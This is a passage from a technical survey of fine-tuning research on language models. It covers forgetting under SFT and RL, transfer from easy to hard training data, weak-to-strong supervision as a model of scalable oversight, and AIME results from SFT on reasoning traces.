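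However, most of the gains are in overall benchmark accuracy, which does not measure how many of the unlearned examples a model later learned. The remedy for missing knowledge also gives the model a lot of new text, which might raise its scores even if missing knowledge was not why it failed to learn those examples.

### Forgetting and distance from the original model

SFT can also weaken skills that the training data doesn't cover, which ULMFiT's gradual unfreezing was meant to prevent. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared several models before and after SFT and found that scores on general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 points. In one case, SFT raised accuracy in mathematics from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model no longer followed formatting instructions.

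Fine-tuning can damage some skills much more than others. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that after Llama3-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on LIMO, a small set of worked mathematics problems, its scores fell in all 14 subject groups of a broad exam. They fell by 12% in engineering and 5.7% in physics, but by only 0.1% in business.

*RL's Razor* looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. It used SFT or RL to train dozens of models from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, with different settings, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. It then compared the best trade-offs that each method achieved between the new task and six unrelated tests. As the new skill improved, scores on the unrelated tests hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. Larger versions of the model, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off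 on chemistry.

To study the cause, the researchers built a much smaller task. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on these measured forgetting. Many different sets of probabilities solve the digit task perfectly, and they can lie at very different distances from the original network. The measure of distance is the KL divergence

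KL = Σ p_0(y) · log( p_0(y) / p(y) )

where p_0 is the original model's probability for answer y and p is the fine-tuned model's.

Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. It is right 80% of the time. Now take two fine-tuned versions that are both right 99% of the time and give each odd digit 0.002. Version A spreads the rest evenly, with 0.198 for each even digit. Version B gives 0.95 to the digit 0 and 0.01 to each of the other four even digits. Then

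KL for A = 0.8 · log(0.16/0.198) + 0.2 · log(0.04/0.002) ≈ 0.43
KL for B = 0.16 · log(0.16/0.95) + 0.64 · log(0.16/0.01) + 0.2 · log(0.04/0.002) ≈ 2.09

B has moved almost five times as far as A for the same accuracy. SFT produces something like B if the training data label every even digit "0", as in one version of the experiment. RL tends towards A because it rewards every even answer, and so strengthens each one roughly in proportion to how often the network already gives it.

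In the digit task, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method was used. Changes in the network's weights accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation.

To test the idea directly, the researchers worked out which correct labels would keep the digit network closest to its original probabilities and used these for SFT. This network forgot even less than the one trained with RL, so SFT does not have to cause more forgetting than RL. On this account, forgetting depends on how far the training answers move the model from where it started.

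### Training on the model's own answers

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues traced the difference to on-policy data. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). For SFT, the models learned from correct answers written by Llama-3.3-70B. For RL, they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. The table shows each model's gain in points on its training task and its average loss on the other tasks.

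| Model | Trained on | SFT: gain | SFT: loss | RL: gain | RL: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

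SFT gained more than RL on IFEval, but in most other cases it gained less and still lost far more. Some of this loss may come from a change in style. After SFT on Countdown, Llama's win rate against GPT-4 in general conversation fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. The model seems more likely to have started answering everything as a number puzzle than to have lost all its knowledge.

RL differs from SFT in several ways, so Chen and colleagues tested them separately. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most cases. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler RL method that does not compare answers, learned less but also forgot little. *RL's Razor* reached a similar conclusion from different experiments. Models trained with RL forgot little even when they did not learn from wrong answers, while models that learned from another model's wrong answers forgot about as much as those trained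 with SFT.

SFT on the model's own answers can also work if the answers are recent enough. Answers collected once, before training, still led to severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, it matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting. This method is much like STaR, except that STaR restarts from the original model each time. Sampling once per epoch also takes less compute than RL, which needs new samples at every step.

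Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises the divergence measured on samples from the training data, while RL minimises it on samples from the model (see the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). In a simulation with a single bell curve, SFT forgot less, as one might expect from an objective that penalises a model for neglecting any part of the target distribution. But with two curves, one for old skills and one near the new task, SFT took probability from the old curve, while RL moved the second curve and left the old one nearly intact. RL also began to forget when the new task lay far from both curves.

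The same paper weakens the claim that KL alone predicts forgetting. Across its smaller models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. On MMLU, training Llama-3.2-1B on its own earlier answers produced a lower KL than training it on the larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) but caused more forgetting (34.6 points against 28.9). KL separates RL from SFT well in these experiments, but it is much less useful for comparing one SFT dataset with another.

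### How much a lower learning rate helps

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, argued that much of the reported damage came from learning rates that were too high. Many earlier experiments had used rates of 5 or 20 millionths, and Lin and colleagues tried 1 millionth. They fine-tuned models on MedCalc, in which a model reads a patient's note and calculates a medical score, and on ESCI, in which it judges how well a product matches a shopper's search. They measured general ability with GSM8K, an instruction-following test and a programming test.

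The lowest rate preserved far more general ability, and accuracy on the new task was usually close to that at higher rates. When the training answers for ESCI consisted only of a label, 5 millionths worked about as well as 1 millionth. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of improbable tokens, which cause the largest updates. They also derived an upper limit on the damage. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new task and a step size λ, it is

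damage ≤ k_1 · Δ + k_2 · Δ² · λ

where k_1 and k_2 depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first, so the formula does not promise that damage will vanish. In practice, some forgetting remained in some cases, and in others the low rate cost noticeable accuracy on the new task.

For these cases they proposed Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), which multiplies the loss on each token by

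w = p^(1/τ)

where p is the model's current probability for the correct token. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that sets τ to the median loss of the sequences in each batch and never lets w fall below 0.01. If τ is 0.5, a token at 0.9 has a weight of 0.81, and a token at 0.1 has a weight of 0.01. A hard token thus counts for little at first and gains weight as the model learns to predict it.

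At the lowest learning rate, TALR raised average general ability from 69.2% to 71.7% over three models but lowered accuracy on MedCalc from 53.4% to 50.1%. It therefore changes the trade-off without clearly improving it. LoRA scored only 18.1% on MedCalc in the same comparison, but this is weak evidence against LoRA, because Thinking Machines Lab found that it needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning.

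These results weaken the claim in *RL's Razor* that a model must forget in order to learn through SFT. The paper's language-model experiments tried SFT learning rates from 1e-5 to 9e-5, all at least ten times Lin and colleagues' lowest rate, so they can't show that forgetting is necessary. The tool-use experiment by Joshi, Srebro and Malach also suggests that it isn't, since gentler training greatly reduced forgetting with little loss of performance on the new task. These findings do less to weaken the link between forgetting and KL, because smaller steps may work precisely by keeping the model closer to its starting point.

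The case for on-policy data also holds up fairly well. Chen and colleagues list one learning rate for each model, so the rate probably does not explain why fresh answers caused less forgetting than old ones. When they lowered the rate for SFT on the model's own initial answers, the model forgot less but did worse on the new task than at the higher rate, even with five times as many epochs. However, their lower rate was still 1e-5, and Lin and colleagues compared only versions of SFT, so neither experiment shows whether SFT at 1e-6 causes as little forgetting as RL.

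### A test of lower learning rates on new facts

A low learning rate is much less effective when the model has to learn new facts. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about 200 invented authors and tested them with multiple-choice questions. They measured forgetting as the average change on four general tests.

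| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts (%) | Qwen3-4B: general tests (points) | Llama-3-8B: new facts (%) | Llama-3-8B: general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| SFT, low learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5 | −2.5 | 63.3 | −4.8 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

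The low rate prevented most of the forgetting but achieved only about half the normal gain on the new facts. TALR did even worse, probably because the improbable tokens it gives less weight to include the names and details that the model has to learn.

FINCH, the method that Prashant and colleagues propose, gives every token its normal weight and changes the learning rate during training:

η = η_base / √(L + ε)

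L is a running average of the training loss, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A loss of 4 halves the rate compared with a loss of 1, and a loss of 0.25 doubles it, up to a fixed maximum. The usual schedule does nearly the reverse, taking its largest steps early, when the loss is still high. The formula comes from a proof that the forgetting in one small step is at most roughly proportional to η · √L. Because the proof gives only an upper limit, the evidence for the method comes mainly from the experiments.

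FINCH is also relevant to Gekhman and colleagues' warning about false answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, ordinary SFT on the invented authors lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 13.9 points, compared with 2.6 for FINCH. A model can learn new facts with much less damage to its truthfulness than ordinary SFT causes. This is less certain for real facts, because the model has no existing knowledge of the invented authors for new facts to interfere with, while most new facts in practice concern people and places it already knows something about.

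## Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

People can usually label easy examples correctly, but labels for hard ones cost more and are less reliable. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) notes that physicists who have a doctorate, or are working towards one, can get as many as 40% of the questions wrong in sufficiently specialised areas. This is part of the wider problem of scalable oversight, which is how to train a model well on tasks where people struggle to judge its answers. If fine-tuning on easy examples also improved a model's answers to hard questions, the problem would be much less serious.

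Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether a model fine-tuned on easy examples generalizes to hard ones. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define difficulty and what they compare the fine-tuned model with.

### Easy data in place of hard data

Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in seven ways. Six reflect what people find hard: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is based on how well four smaller models predict the answer. The measures correlated only weakly with one another.

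The main experiments used Llama-2-70B, a model that had only been pretrained, and compared three ways of giving it examples. In-context learning puts eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and does not change the model's weights. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. QLoRA, the only one of the three that counts as SFT here, is LoRA fine-tuning applied to a compressed copy of the model. The probe and QLoRA had only 160 training examples, because the datasets contained too few hard questions to train on more and still leave enough for testing.

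To compare easy with hard training data, the researchers calculated

share recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

where each term is the accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy data, hard data or no data. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gain. The table gives the results for in-context learning.

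| Dataset | Easy training examples | Hard test questions | Share recovered (%) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | grades 3–5 | grade 8 | 96 | ±10 |
| ARC | low expert rating | high expert rating | 98 | ±36 |
| ARC | simpler kinds of thinking | more complex kinds | 100 | ±20 |
| MMLU, science and maths | high school | college | 97 | ±59 |
| StrategyQA, general knowledge | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72 | ±93 |
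| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79 | ±60 |

The estimates in the last three rows are very imprecise. The interval for StrategyQA runs from below zero to well over 100%, and neither the StrategyQA nor the MMLU estimate is statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08 for both). With QLoRA, the share stayed between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA but was lower on GSM8K.

On ARC there was also little gain to recover, since Llama-2-70B got 85.9% of the whole dataset right with no examples and 91.8% with ten. The gain on GSM8K was much larger, from 4.8% to 56.2%, but eight worked examples can't have taught the model arithmetic. Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples bring out knowledge and skills the model already has, much as LIMA argued for demonstrations. Learning the answer format doesn't fully explain the results, because trivially simple questions in the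 same format generally made worse examples.

Transfer weakened as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gain, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. Both training sets came from ARC and the test questions came from MMLU, so the change of dataset may explain some of the shortfall.

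On a fixed labeling budget, easy data can be a better choice than hard data. In tests with linear probes, training on easy data usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions when hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones. It also did better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

### Difficulty estimated from thousands of models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, let models' results determine which questions were hard. They collected the answers of thousands of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested open models on standard benchmarks. To turn these into difficulty ratings, they used the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

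P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty −1, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. A model with an ability of 2 has a 27% chance at difficulty 3.

A program then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the right and wrong answers. At the best fit, the formula's predicted number of models solving each question equals the number that did. So if every model has answered every question, ranking the questions by difficulty gives essentially the same order as counting how many models solved each one.

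Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each dataset from easiest to hardest and cut the list into ten bins of equal size.

| Dataset | Content | Questions | Questions per bin | Models used for rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | school science | 1,170 | 117 | 5,611 |
| GSM8K | grade-school word problems | 1,319 | about 132 | 5,870 |
| MATH | competition problems, level 5 only | 1,324 | about 132 | 4,437 |
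| BBH | many kinds of reasoning task | 5,250 | 525 | 4,354 |
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions in many subjects | 12,032 | about 1,203 | 4,359 |
| MuSR | questions about long stories | 756 | about 76 | 4,433 |

The ratings seem reliable. Ratings based on a random quarter of the models put the examples in almost the same order. Two newer Qwen3 models, whose answers were not used in the ratings, also did worse as the bins got harder.

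The researchers then fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, four from the Qwen 2.5 family and three from Llama 3. They trained all the parameters of each model on one bin for five epochs, tested the model on the other nine bins, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy before fine-tuning. They repeated this for every bin.

Gains were largest in difficulty bins close to the training bin and shrank as the gap widened, sometimes until the model did worse than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest bin improved on neighbouring bins but not on the harder half. Transfer from hard to easy questions was also limited, and on BBH, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on easy questions.

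On ARC, training on almost any bin left the scores unchanged. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across many bins, while the Llama models mostly did not.

### Why the results disagree

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier work overestimated transfer because it relied on human ideas of difficulty. If those ideas poorly predict what is hard for models, an "easy" and a "hard" set may be about equally difficult for a model, which would explain why either works as training data. A third-grade question in ARC asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest bin, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams was in the easiest bin. The number of reasoning steps correlated with Rasch difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH.

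This can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell as difficulty rose on human measures, and that training on easy data also worked well on their one model-based measure of difficulty. But they compared only the easiest and hardest parts of each dataset, while splitting the data into ten bins by difficulty can show transfer declining gradually.

Hase and colleagues ask whether easy data is as good as hard data, while Kordi and colleagues ask whether training on either improves on the original model. ARC shows how the answers can differ. If no training data raises the score, easy data is as good as hard data, but neither helps. Kordi and colleagues also had to leave out tests on the training bin, because the questions were the same, so they could not measure how much hard training data helps on new questions of equal difficulty.

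The choice of models probably matters as well. Llama-2-70B had never been trained to answer questions in a conversation, so even easy examples could draw out much of the ability it already had. The instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models had already been through that training. Further SFT can make such models worse even when the training and test problems are equally hard. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions from the ordinary GSM8K and MATH training sets. Its accuracy fell from 88.4% to 75.4% on GSM8K and from 68.8% to 42.0% on MATH. Kordi and colleagues also found that training on MATH's own solutions lowered every model's score, so they used correct solutions sampled from Qwen and Llama models instead. This fits the finding in *Retaining by Doing* that training on text close to a model's own output does less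 damage.

A score below the starting point is therefore weak evidence that difficulty caused the drop. But general damage would affect all the bins, so it doesn't easily explain why gains cluster near the training bin.

### How far to trust the ten bins

Each GSM8K bin has only about 132 questions. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 4.4 points, and one question changes the score by 0.8 points. MuSR's bins are even smaller. The researchers also used only one random seed, which is a greater weakness with so little data. All seven models showed the same general pattern, but they shared the same bins, so they are not seven independent tests. MMLU-Pro has about 1,200 questions per bin and provides the strongest evidence.

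Models trained on larger bins also get more updates. With eight examples per batch, five epochs come to about 85 updates on a GSM8K bin and about 750 on an MMLU-Pro bin, so some of the differences between datasets may come from the amount of training.

Difficulty could also be confounded with task type. BBH mixes many kinds of task, some presumably easier than others, so neighbouring bins may have more kinds of task in common. A model trained on one bin could then improve on a neighbouring bin mostly because it has practised the same kinds of task, rather than because the two bins are similarly difficult.

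An earlier experiment with chess puzzles avoids several of these problems. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used puzzles from Lichess, which rates each puzzle's difficulty by how well people do on it. They fine-tuned pretrained models from the GPT-4 family on easy puzzles, usually 50,000 of them, and tested the models on puzzles rated 2,000 or more. Training on puzzles rated at most 900 or 1,200 often improved results on puzzles rated up to about 1,500. On the hardest puzzles, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

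Transfer therefore weakened as the gap in difficulty between training and test examples grew, even with human difficulty ratings, plenty of data and models without instruction tuning. A plausible reading of all three experiments is that training on easy examples works well when a model already has the ability needed for the harder ones and only has to apply it to the task, but helps much less when the model lacks that ability.

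### Reward models carry over better than solvers

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model that learns to check easy solutions might be able to check hard ones too. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* with two sizes of Llemma, treating levels 1–3 of the MATH dataset as easy and levels 4–5 as hard.

They first fine-tuned solvers on worked solutions to either problems of all levels or only the easy ones. They used two sets of solutions, one from GPT-4 and a higher-quality one from ChatGPT. The table shows the solvers' accuracy on 500 test problems of all levels.

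| Model | Source of solutions | Trained on all levels (%) | Trained on levels 1–3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B | GPT-4 | 20.6 | 19.8 |
| Llemma-7B | ChatGPT | 31.4 | 30.0 |
| Llemma-34B | GPT-4 | 25.6 | 24.8 |
| Llemma-34B | ChatGPT | 35.4 | 32.2 |

Leaving the hard problems out of training lowered average scores by 0.8 to 3.2 points. These averages include easy test problems, and when the researchers separated the 7-billion-parameter model's results by difficulty, the drop was entirely on the easy ones. On hard problems, a solver trained on ChatGPT's solutions to easy problems scored 14.9%, against 13.7% for one trained on all levels. That gap is only about three problems, so the hard training data made no clear difference to performance on hard problems.

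The researchers then trained reward models on easy problems, mainly to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. As with OpenAI's verifiers for GSM8K, the system scores many solutions to each problem, but it then adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same final answer. This weighted vote beat a simple majority vote, by a wider margin on hard problems. By re-ranking 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter system reached 52.5% accuracy across all difficulty levels.

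Results were similar in programming. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, fine-tuned on introductory exercises, solved 6.0% of interview-level problems when it gave one answer per problem. Using a reward model trained on the same exercises to pick the best of 16 answers raised this to 10.7%.

Improving the solver itself was harder. The researchers used the reward model in RL, including on hard problems for which the solver had no reference solutions. Starting from the solver trained on ChatGPT's easy solutions, RL raised accuracy from 44.1% to 53.8% on easy problems but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones. The paper's best 7-billion-parameter result, 34.0% overall, slightly exceeded the 33.0% of an earlier system trained on all levels, but most of the improvement came from easy problems. The paper therefore gives much stronger evidence that the ability to check solutions carries over to harder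 problems than that training with a checker teaches a model to solve them.

### Choosing the difficulty of training data

More recent results mostly favour including hard examples, as long as the model can learn from them. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the share of hard examples in a translation system's training data while keeping the amount of data fixed. The system's accuracy in using the required terms rose from 78.7% with only easy examples to 89.9% with only hard ones. Training on a mix in which a quarter of the examples were hard achieved 71% of that gain.

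*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that, on planning tasks, training on easy cases improved results on hard ones with every method tested except plain SFT. RL with GRPO did best.

Hard training data helps RL in some studies and hurts it in others. Chen and colleagues used RL to train Qwen models with 3 or 7 billion parameters on one difficulty level of MATH at a time. Models trained on hard levels did well on easier ones, while models trained on easy levels struggled with harder ones. This difference almost disappeared in the average over all levels. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports that harder data hurt a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 29.0% on level 4 after RL on levels 1–3 but only 12.5% after RL on all five levels. One likely reason is that a small model rarely solves the hardest problems.

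Training on a mixture of easy and hard examples may be the safest choice. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger model's feedback on them. Training only on GSM8K or only on extremely hard problems generally gave worse results than training on problems with a wide range of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues also recommend a range of difficulty for SFT, though they did not test mixtures.

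### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Another way to study oversight is to give the model labels for hard questions but let some of them be wrong. This is closer to what would happen if people had to supervise a model more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a small model in place of the human supervisor:

1. Fine-tune a small, weak model on correct labels.
2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included.
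3. Fine-tune a larger, stronger model on those labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the strong model on correct labels, as a ceiling.

They called it weak-to-strong generalization when the strong model, the student, outperforms its weak supervisor. To measure it, they defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

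With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 text-classification datasets | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | larger share recovered |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size | smaller share recovered |
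| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% | no clear improvement |

The poor result on preferences is worrying for oversight, because reward models like InstructGPT's learn from such comparisons.

PGR can also make fine-tuning look better than it is. Suppose the strong model in the example above already scored 80% before fine-tuning. Training on the weak labels would then have made it worse, even though the PGR is 0.5. This happened in some of the chess experiments with much weaker supervisors. Hase and colleagues chose the untrained strong model as their baseline for this reason.

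### Why a student can beat its supervisor

The cross-entropy loss rewards the student for copying every label, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a student that copied its supervisor perfectly would make the same mistakes, and the PGR would be zero. But the student has already learned much about the task in pretraining, so the correct rule may be easier for it to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. The loss also allowed BERT to learn shortcuts on entailment, where they were easier to learn than the correct rule.

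The experiments support this explanation. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors, although they had more capacity to memorise them. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within a single epoch, as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. On text classification, stopping when true accuracy peaked raised the PGR by 15 points compared with the end of training. Finding that peak requires correct labels, which a real supervisor would not have.

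Later theory reaches similar conclusions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's classification error that depend on the weak model's accuracy, how well its confidence matches that accuracy, and how closely the student fits the weak model's labels.

### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues changed the loss so that the student could keep its own answer when it disagreed with the supervisor:

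L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

CE is the cross-entropy, f is the student's probability for a label, and f_w is the supervisor's. The student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1 is f̂. The weight α rises from 0 to its final value over the first fifth of training, so the loss depends mostly on the weak labels at the start. The final value is 0.75 for the largest students.

The formula is equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy with a mixed target:

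target = (1 − α) · f_w + α · f̂

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.8 probability of being true, while the student gives it 0.3. Plain fine-tuning pushes the student up towards 0.8. If the student's 0.3 is rounded to 0 and given a weight α of 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, and training pushes the student slightly down instead.

With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on text classification from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, whose own predictions were presumably less reliable, it gave slightly worse results than the plain loss. Setting the rounding threshold also requires knowing roughly how many examples belong to each class. The classes in these experiments were balanced, so the threshold rounded half of each batch up to 1. This works for true-or-false questions but not for writing an essay or a program.

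In chess, training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, also helped. For predicting which answers people prefer, first training the student on the text of the answers, without the preference labels, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points.

Burns and colleagues warn that the setup may be too optimistic. Their models' pretraining data probably included human-written text about many of these tasks, whereas a model far beyond human ability would have no such examples of the answers people want from it. Such a model might also imitate human mistakes more easily than the GPT-4 models imitated a smaller model's mistakes, because it would have been trained on so much human writing.

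### Automated research on weak-to-strong training

In 2026, Anthropic used the problem to test whether AI agents can do alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor and one with 4 billion as the student. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

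One of the agents' simpler methods kept SFT but changed the order of the data. It trained the student for two epochs on the half of the examples where the supervisor was most confident, then for three epochs on the full set at half the learning rate. This alone achieved a PGR of 0.68. Other methods used the strong model's own predictions to correct the weak labels, which is similar to the confidence loss.

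The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which made it easier to fit a method to one dataset. The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on new tasks. The best one also worked for checking mathematics and code, while the other worked only for mathematics. When they adapted one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, the score improved by 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect they did not draw out the larger model's own judgments well enough, because they asked it only to choose between two answers in one token, without reasoning first.

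## AIME 2024: which competition problems fine-tuning on reasoning traces solves

Besides labels, a strong model can supply reasoning traces, which are full solutions that include its checks and changes of direction. Developers can use these traces as the target text for SFT. In early 2025, two groups reported that fine-tuning an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 traces raised its score on the 2024 AIME above that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Sun and colleagues then analyzed results on the exam problem by problem in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*. Small sets of traces made the model reliable on problems of medium difficulty, harder problems needed far more data, and SFT barely improved performance on the hardest four.

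The problems cover secondary-school topics such as algebra, geometry, counting and probability. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare. Because there are only 30 problems, each one counts for 3.3 percentage points of the score.

### s1 and LIMO: about 1,000 traces each

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and those that either the 7-billion or 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct could already solve. They then picked 1,000 questions from 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers correct, which the researchers accepted because they wanted to capture the reasoning process.

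Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these traces took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. A technique called budget forcing raised the score by two more problems, to 56.7%, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview. When the model generates a marker to stop reasoning, the program replaces it with the word "Wait", so the model continues and often rechecks its work. In one example, it had counted two r's in "raspberry" and found the third after the "Wait".

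In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose 817 problems from tens of millions, keeping ones that even strong reasoning models often failed to solve. They collected solutions from people and from models including DeepSeek-R1, discarded wrong ones, and selected for clear structure and frequent checking. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model on these solutions raised its AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%, while training it on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions instead lowered the score to 6.5%.

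Both groups credited their results to careful selection of training examples. In the s1 experiments, training on 1,000 random questions from the pool gave 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one problem more than the selected 1,000. The 95% interval for the difference between the full pool and the selected 1,000 runs from −13 to +20 points, so it's unclear whether the other 58,000 traces helped. Ye and colleagues compared training on 500 easy problems with training on 500 from past AIME exams, all solved by R1, and the harder set gave an AIME score about 16 points higher. Past AIME problems are also the closest match to the test, which may explain part of the gain.

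### Four tiers of problem

Sun and colleagues sorted the exam's problems by how often existing models solved them. They classed four problems as easy because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved them more than half the time without further training. Ten were medium because a model fine-tuned on a small set of traces solved them more than half the time. They called the four problems on which models scored below 10% "extremely hard" and the remaining 12 hard.

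The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over eight attempts at each problem. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model trained with RL, and STILL-3 can run Python code while it reasons. s1 and s1.1 were trained on the same questions, but s1 used reasoning traces from Gemini and s1.1 used traces from R1 (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026).

| Model | Reasoning traces for SFT | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard | All 30 |
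|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 14.6 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 96.9 | 58.8 | 8.3 | 0 | 35.8 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 91.3 | 31.3 | 0 | 56.3 |
| LIMO | 817 | 100 | 87.5 | 28.1 | 0 | 53.8 |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 100 | 95.0 | 47.9 | 0 | 64.2 |
| R1-Distill, 32B | 800,000 | 100 | 92.5 | 50.0 | 0 | 64.2 |
| OpenThinker2 | about 1 million | 100 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0 | 71.7 |
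| QwQ-32B | not public | 100 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 3.1 | 75.0 |
| STILL-3 | – | 100 | 97.5 | 72.9 | 25.0 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 100 | 98.8 | 78.1 | 9.4 | 78.8 |

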